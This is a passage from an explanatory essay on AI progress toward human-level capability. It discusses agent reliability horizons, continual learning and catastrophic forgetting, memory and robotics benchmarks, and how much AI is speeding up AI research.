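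How much a failure matters depends on whether anyone notices it in time. A 50% success rate is useful for writing a program that can be thoroughly tested, because the agent can try again if the program fails. It would be useless for paying invoices or changing a hospital's records. Under the constant-risk model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. To do a full day's work with 99% reliability, it would need a horizon of about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks.

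Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well. METR doesn't report one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faulty instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% trends have been alike, but applying those trends to the reliability many jobs require is an extrapolation.

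An Automated Coder could fail more often than an AI doing most of these jobs, since automatic tests catch many mistakes and the code is easy to restore. A general remote worker would need to be better at noticing its mistakes and knowing when to ask for help. It would also have to handle projects that last for months. A human newcomer gradually becomes an expert over the course of such a project, but METR's tests end long before that could happen.

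## Learning from experience after training

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training has ended. A programmer who joins a company in January knowing nothing about its codebase may be the person colleagues consult about it by July. A model with fixed weights can't develop like that, though the software around it can save notes. People who call continual learning the missing ability often fail to distinguish between remembering events, acquiring a skill, and learning from few examples.

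### Memory, skill and sample efficiency

Remembering an event means being able to recall it later, for instance that a customer complained about a late delivery in March. Acquiring a skill means getting better at something through practice, whether or not you can recall the practice. Some people with severe amnesia get better from day to day at tracing a shape in a mirror, although they don't remember having tried it. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level.

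An AI system can store new information without becoming more skilled. A database, for example, stores events perfectly but never gets better at any task. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the ten-ability definition, points out that a system could improve on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage by learning to read and write an external memory, without improving at anything else. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces *ImprintBench*, which goes beyond recall to test whether a system given new facts can drop outdated beliefs and combine the new facts with what it already knew.

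AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, became very skilled without being sample-efficient. After learning from records of human games, it played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Bouchard (2025) compares this with a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. Even against this deliberate overestimate, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person comes to the game already knowing how to see, plan and use a computer. But Bouchard also mentions that some top players conjecture that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because opponents who played it repeatedly learned to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

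Language models learn inefficiently in training but can learn quickly within a single session. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person, without any change to its weights.

### Why new learning can erase old

Developers could let a model keep adjusting its weights as it works, but the same weights store everything it already knows. A very small network shows the difficulty. Its output is

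$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Both weights start at 1, so the network correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose it now has to learn to give 3 for the input (1, 0). The second number is zero, so only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises that weight from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both examples right, but training on the new example alone doesn't change the second weight.

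In a large network, a small training step of size η on new material changes the loss on old material by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the gradients for a new task and an old one mostly agree, training on the new task also helps with the old one. If they conflict, each training step makes the model slightly worse at the old task, and thousands of steps can ruin a skill that the new data never exercises. Researchers described this problem in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Pretraining largely avoids it by mixing all kinds of text, so the model keeps practising older skills as it learns new ones.

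One remedy, called replay, copies this by mixing stored old examples with the new ones. In the small network, replay would lead to the weights 3 and −1. Other methods penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, train the network to keep giving its earlier answers, or freeze the old weights and add a few new ones.

These methods can be valuable in narrow applications. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The factory machines produce so much data that storing it all and retraining repeatedly is often impractical. Continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives and cut cost-related measures by more than 40%. But a model that predicts when machines need maintenance has far fewer skills to lose than a language model. According to Sequoia Capital, Rich Sutton's optimism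 about curing forgetting in general rests on the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

### Four substitutes and what they lose

The simplest way to give a language model something like experience is to keep its whole history in the context window. The model can use a correction immediately, and nothing gets lost in a summary. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing essays with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. After he rewrote those paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. Keeping the session open forever isn't practical, because the history becomes too long and each new token takes more computation to produce as it grows. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours a day processes 1.4 million tokens in a day and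 about 180 million in six months of working days.

Written notes are much cheaper. The harness saves them in files, and the model searches for relevant ones. They can hold an almost unlimited number of facts, but only those that somebody thought to write down. Patel found that Claude Code, which summarises long sessions, would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He also doubts that notes can convey skills. In his analogy, each saxophone student tries once, fails, and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. None of them would learn to play, however good the instructions became.

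Regular retraining puts skills into the model's weights. A developer collects records of deployed agents' work, selects the good ones, mixes them with older data to prevent forgetting, and releases an updated model weeks or months later. This requires another training run and some way of grading the work. It also favours lessons that many customers have in common, because one employer's preferences make up a tiny part of the data. That employer may also refuse to let the developer use its records.

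Updating the weights during use could in principle preserve a skill that is specific to one workplace and hard to put into words, which the other three approaches lose. But it is also the approach most prone to forgetting, since each update relies on a few recent examples. The provider would have to store separate weights, or at least a small set of additional ones, for every customer, and check that each altered model still behaved well.

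### What agents gain from experience so far

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much agents improve over a series of related problems. In one of its six series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers the database's quirks, such as prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods, needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

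Each system did the problems both with its memory of earlier ones and starting fresh every time. Its gain is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivered:

$$G = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

If an agent earns 40 points out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with memory, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. Subtracting the fresh score matters because a strong model can do well on every problem without learning anything along the way.

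| Form of memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
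| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for notepads and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. The notepad with Sonnet was the best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but worse at learning anything new. The top system clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels, but gained almost nothing in poker, disease studies, or a software codebase. The codebase result could mean that the agent learned little, or that it could find what it needed by rereading the code.

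These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and later ones do better. Parth Asawa told Snorkel AI that Claude Fable outperformed Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark after Anthropic trained it to extract general rules and manage its own memory. That looks like incremental improvement, but Asawa still expects weight updates to have the higher ceiling.

Experience seems to speed up agents' early progress more than it improves their final results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents that kept their earlier sessions and files led the same agents starting fresh by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Some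 of the early lead probably came just from submitting sooner, since an agent scores zero until it submits something. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with its memory than without.

Qin and colleagues also gave agents written insights from relevant earlier tasks and compared them with agents given shuffled insights or none. The relevant insights changed how agents began and what they tried, but didn't reliably improve the final result. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs. Half an hour may also be too short for accumulated knowledge to matter much, since part of a researcher's advantage after a year in a field is knowing which month-long projects to avoid.

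The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary employment. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task has five successive assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of all assignments and finishing 23.3% of the tasks. When agents received feedback on a failure and could try again, completion rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These results are weaker evidence about learning than the gain in *Continual Learning Bench*, because an agent could fail an assignment for lack of ordinary competence, and one failure prevents it from attempting the later ones.

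All three experiments left the weights unchanged, so they test notes and context, not what a model could learn by retraining as it works.

### The case that AI can't replace workers without it

Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He reached this view after spending more than a hundred hours on AI tools for his podcast. He rated models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and still found that impressive. He thought the fundamental problem was that they didn't get better over time as a person would, so he still hired someone to do the transcripts. In June 2025, he estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, however much data companies collected about office tasks.

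His later essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes a human assistant valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every such detail of every job, but a human assistant can learn these details from a few corrections.

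Patel also argues that AI companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet would be pointless if they expected to have a humanlike learner soon. This is a weak inference, as he partly concedes, because teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Interconnects makes a more basic objection, that Patel is describing a systems problem and not a learning problem. On this view, a model with well-organised access to everything he had published and records of how it performed could already give useful advice. The results of Asawa and colleagues suggest that such systems fell well short in early 2026, when the best delivered a quarter of the possible improvement.

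Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper fault is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He told Patel this in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in November 2025. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does almost as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

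People may learn faster than models partly because evolution gives them knowledge that models have to learn from data. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which would help explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better method of learning. Part of this method may be an internal sense of how well things are going, which lets the teenager notice a bad turn without waiting for an instructor to grade it. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy.

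People learn from far less practice than models do, which is a good argument that a better learning method exists. It is less clear that AI needs such a method to match people at a particular task. Models now outperform nearly everyone at mathematics, presumably still after far more practice than any mathematician gets. The amount of practice doesn't matter to an employer who uses the system after training, unless the job requires something that training left out.

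### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo argues that pooled experience, files of notes and regular retraining could substitute for humanlike learning, even if AI is still far from human level. In his December 2025 comments for AI Futures, he said he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far covered only a small part of that distance. The company he imagines would also train its models on a much wider range of tasks, some far longer, and quickly build new training environments whenever agents lacked a skill.

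Pooling turns a shortage of efficiency into a question of numbers. If an AI needs *k* times as much experience as a person, and *N* copies gather it in parallel, then ideally

$$T_{\text{fleet}} = \frac{k}{N}\,T_{\text{person}}$$

A reader commenting on Patel's December essay imagines agents that need 1,000 times as much data as a person but have tens of thousands of copies at work. A single copy would take 500 years to learn what a person learns in six months, but 10,000 copies learning together would take about 18 days.

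The substitution depends on how many copies face the same kind of task. Thousands of copies may prepare similar tax returns, but only one may work for a particular laboratory with its own way of preparing slides. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant will rarely meet anything important that the others missed. Some experience is scarce for everyone. The reader's comment gives the example of winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand wars. Bouchard points out that privacy keeps almost all psychotherapy sessions out of any dataset.

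AI research is unusually well suited to retraining on the pooled experience of many agents instead of having each agent learn on its own. A leading company can run thousands of agents on one codebase, record everything they do, and retrain the model whenever it likes. Pooling can't shorten the wait for a result that takes months to appear, but a human researcher has to wait for it too.

Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of learning, which people have worked on for most of a century. The reader replies that AI would only need to speed up the usual research process, not solve the problem alone. If ten years of research remain and AI makes it five times faster, the work would take two. Systems with fixed weights have since helped to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for even longer, which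 supports the reader's reply. However, solutions to those problems could be checked exactly, while testing whether a new learning method still works after months of use takes time.

### A new video editor's first six months

Patel's test is whether an AI video editor can, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, he estimated a 50% chance of this by 2032. The table divides those six months into parts. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

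| What the editor learns | Notes and long context | Retraining on many customers' work | Weight updates for this employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House rules, file locations, who approves what | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Past decisions and the reasons for them | Only if someone records the reasons | No | Partly |
| Editing technique in general | Little | Yes | Not needed |
| This presenter's taste, from a few dozen corrections | Partly, by storing examples | Little | Yes, if the model can learn from so few |
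| What keeps this audience watching | Partly, through viewing figures | Partly, where audiences are alike | Yes, but slowly |
| Dropping old habits when the format changes | Unreliable | Too slow | Yes, if the update doesn't damage other skills |

Notes can cover most of what an editor learns in the first week, and retraining may give the AI better general technique than a human editor has. That leaves the tastes of the presenter and the audience, which are why Patel would keep a particular editor instead of hiring a new one each month. Learning those tastes fully seems to require both lasting weight updates and enough sample efficiency to learn from a few dozen examples.

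The gap would be smaller for a new engineer at an AI company. Most of what she needs to know is already recorded in code, experiment logs and messages. Thousands of agents also work for the same company, so lessons that elsewhere would be specific to one customer are common to many agents there.

### Which definitions require continual learning

An Automated Coder probably doesn't need humanlike continual learning, since it can reread the project's code and consult its notes.

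The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI is harder to meet. Learning on the job affects how well someone does most of their other tasks, though it may look like a small part of a job description, and a professional at the 90th percentile has usually had years to learn an employer's ways. If Patel is right, far more than a tenth of the tasks in many occupations depend on such learning. But the panel's definition concerns results, so a system that achieved them through notes and retraining would qualify if it stayed within the cost limit. FAOL similarly allows a machine to be retrained for each occupation, but occupations that produce little data, such as psychotherapy, would still require a machine that learns efficiently. HLMI includes every task, so it also covers learning an unfamiliar trade from a short apprenticeship, and any substitute for learning from experience would have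 to do that more cheaply than a person.

A system might have the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require and still need far more practice than a person to acquire a new skill. Such a system would not meet ARC Prize's definition, which requires AI to learn as efficiently as people do. Sutskever would also define the goal by the ability to learn. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a human being "is not an AGI" in the usual sense, because no one person knows how to do every job. He said the system to aim for is more like a brilliant 15-year-old who could be sent to learn any job.

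## Perceiving and acting in the physical world

Sutskever's brilliant 15-year-old could learn both plumbing and accounting. HLMI and FAOL require machines to do manual work such as plumbing, while narrower definitions exclude it.

A definition of human-level AI can exclude manual work and still require a lot of physical understanding. An architect, for example, has to picture how a staircase turns, even though she never has to lay a brick. Visual processing also makes up a tenth of the ten-ability score. So most definitions require an AI to perceive and reason about physical things, but only the broadest also require it to handle them.

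### World models and LeCun's argument

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, ideally including what each possible action would change. It estimates the next state from the present state *s* and an action *a*:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A robot with a good world model can predict the results of an action before taking it. If the model predicts that pulling a tablecloth will bring down the glasses on it, the robot can move the glasses first.

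Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text can't produce such a model. People seldom write down what everyone already knows about objects, such as how a wet plate slides in the hand. LeCun also compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow of information from the eyes at about two megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

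That is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison makes it plausible that text leaves a lot out, but it is weaker than it looks, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave.

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the tokens come from a fixed list, but a model trained to predict raw video can't do the same for every possible next frame because there are too many to list. Much of what changes between frames is also unpredictable and unimportant, like leaves moving in the wind. A model that has to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities into a blur.

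LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a video. An encoder *E* turns the visible part *x* into a list of numbers, and a near-copy of it, *E′*, does the same for the hidden part *y*. A predictor *P* tries to get from one list to the other, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the truth:

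$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - E'(y) \rVert$$

The representation can keep the position of a tree and drop the flutter of its leaves. The encoder could make prediction perfect by giving the same numbers for every video, but the representation would then be useless. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, avoids this by letting *E′* slowly follow *E* instead of adjusting *E′* directly to reduce the loss.

Some evidence suggests that this works. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video 98% of the time. Pixel-predicting models and language models that accept video did little better than chance. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a robot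 arm, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time.

### Seeing, and knowing what is possible

Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8% on part of SPACE, Apple's test of spatial reasoning, compared with 88.9% for the average person. On MindCube, which tests memory for a spatial layout, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average. IntPhys 2, a newer test from Meta, involves judging whether a video is physically plausible. People are right nearly every time, but in 2025 the best models barely beat chance. Meta found that video models in general did no better, so LeCun's approach hadn't solved intuitive physics either.

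These scores are now out of date. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, scored 27 points higher on SPACE. At that pace, models would have reached the human average around June 2026, though progress often slows as scores approach a test's maximum.

Spatial skill has clearly improved since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that these models made people wonder whether Astra could also control robots. An OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

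RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test, can measure understanding separately from manipulation. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding. All four lost to Paimon, a specialised model, at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it with both hands. It could make the right movement but had to be told which one to use. How to hold a pot is the kind of everyday knowledge that LeCun expects text to leave out.

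### How robots learn to act

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Other software had to turn each step into movement, which was the harder part. The following year, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Williams explains that the result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. It takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs numbers that specify the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many handling tasks.

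Most of these demonstrations come from people operating robots by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had designed a set of challenges for such robots said that an operator typically performs a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. Remote control also helps to show whether a failure comes from software or hardware. If an operator can fold a shirt with the robot but a model can't, the robot's hands are good enough and the problem is how the model controls them.

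Robot data are scarce because somebody has to produce them in real time. People had already put text on the internet for other reasons, but Google spent 17 months collecting RT-2's demonstrations with 13 robots. Data recorded with one kind of robot hand may also be of little use for another. Simulated data are much cheaper to produce. Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn real scenes into simulated training data, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). But simulators reproduce friction and soft materials only roughly, so a skill learned in simulation can fail on a real robot.

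More demonstrations have achieved more than some experts expected. One roboticist had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras.

### What robots could do in November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. Google and its partners tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed and put them into the right containers. Another model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

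This was real work in an operating factory, but it was a single task, and Google called it a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would leave about 20 errors for someone to find.

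Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the kind of task. A success rate can double only if it starts at 50% or below, so the largest improvements probably came on tasks that the earlier models usually failed. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, also failed most attempts at some tasks. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

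Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which general language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice runs, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

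Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, and every model could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages. These four tasks seem to account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which leaves 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six tasks. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. The test covers far more than the Mercedes trial, but it doesn't show whether the same programs would work on a real robot. Results also depend on the controls a model receives. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly and did better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

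Tests on real robots show similar progress from a lower starting point. XDOF, a robotics company, had models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Laundry is therefore possible in principle, even though every model failed at it in the simulation.

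### General progress or a separate method

Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to close these gaps without a new method. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist at MIT, takes the opposite view, that handling objects has little to do with what language models learn. In an article reposted as *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he writes, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

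Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) offers the best evidence against Brooks. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Among 21 language models, those better at coding are usually also better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81).

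The newest leaders don't fit that pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding scores predict on Playground's index, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Also adjusting for a measure of general intelligence hardly changes this. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70, whereas from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317. If general progress explained all of the gains in robot ratings, the Gemini models should have gained more.

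Playground suspects that some companies have started training their general models specifically for robots. It has no direct evidence, but OpenAI employs robotics staff, and the explanation fits the figures. If this is right, Khoja and Hiscott gave only part of the reason. They may still have judged the size of the advance correctly, because training an existing model on more robot tasks is an incremental improvement, and robots may need their own data but not a new method.

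LeCun could reply that these models still lack what makes people quick and sure with their hands. Astra often pauses for seconds between movements, too long to catch a falling glass, and it is too large to run on board a robot. Researchers who spoke to Williams disagreed about whether one large model could eventually do everything. But a large model can plan and direct a smaller, faster one that controls movement, as in Google's work at Mercedes. A new method such as JEPA might make robots much cheaper to train, since V-JEPA 2 needed so few robot recordings. But the results of 2026 make it harder to argue that robots need a new method to reach human level.

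Cost may take longer to fix. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully finishes about one in ten. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation, most of which goes to failed attempts. Playground calculates that if progress continued for a year at the pace seen since September, the best model would finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. That projection uses less than three months of data and depends heavily on two models released eight days apart. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would finish only a quarter of the tasks.

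Even the optimistic figure comes to about $240 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. A robot that could do almost every chore would still fail the cost condition in HLMI and FAOL until the price of computation fell much further.

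## The abilities needed to automate AI research

People may not have to make every advance towards human-level AI themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

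Good's machine is already superintelligent. A newer version, the hand-off argument, starts from a weaker machine that only has to be good at AI research:

1. AI can learn to do AI research before it has all the other abilities that human-level AI requires.
2. AI that can do this research will make progress at least as fast as the people it replaces.
3. Research can supply the abilities that are still missing.

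If all of this is true, people only need to develop AI that can do AI research, and AI can make the remaining advances. For example, human-level AI might require humanlike learning, but people wouldn't have to invent it. Kokotajlo's case for treating humanlike learning as a long-run advance depends on this argument.

### Coding and research taste

AI Futures divides the work of improving AI software into coding and research taste. Coding turns an idea into a working experiment. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing conclusions from results. An Automated Coder takes over only the coding. The group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete.

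A company with an Automated Coder could still have to wait for its experiments to run. Suppose a team takes two days to program an experiment, which then runs for eight days on the team's chips. Instant programming would shorten the cycle from ten days to eight. The Automated Coder could also program a hundred experiments at once, but the company wouldn't have enough chips to run them all, so its choice of experiments would matter more.

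A simple formula shows how the parts fit together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, treat taste as a multiplier on that computing power, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Together these assumptions give

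$$R = \sqrt{L \times T \times C}$$

where *R* is the speed of research, *L* is labour, *T* is taste and *C* is computing power for experiments. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour and nothing else changes, research goes only ten times as fast. The real limit could be tighter. If every hour of labour needed a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, if a line of code is still worth as much. For instance, if coding and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree, and the assumption about the value of code is doubtful.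 A reader of Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### How much AI speeds up research now

AI agents already do a large amount of the research work at leading companies, according to reports by Anthropic and OpenAI that Jaffe and Sherburn cite, but it is hard to say how much. If agents completed half of the tasks they received, they couldn't necessarily do half of the company's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate also might not rise even when agents improve, since people tend to give better agents harder work.

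METR assessed the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's central finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate doesn't apply to late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger role.

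Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish two possible reasons why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

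Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for AI to improve twice as fast. AI improves through growth in training compute and through better software. If software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of the improvement, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Research speed rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easiest ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten.

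That number depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same reasoning implies that researchers work about three times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, close to her figure of ten, but such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer these questions accurately.

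People can also work faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately, because AI leads people to do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before it made them quick. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times faster at making charts, but her paper may need only two of them.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can choose experiments as well as experts do. To separate this skill from coding, they had each model or expert only describe the experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 programmed every experiment, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The model or expert then planned the next experiment, and this continued until they had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

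The eight tasks are secret so that developers can't train models on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they didn't use. The task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, taken from messy web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in those languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A good researcher has to find out how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the Chinese ones.

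At least two experts attempted each task, out of 24 who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

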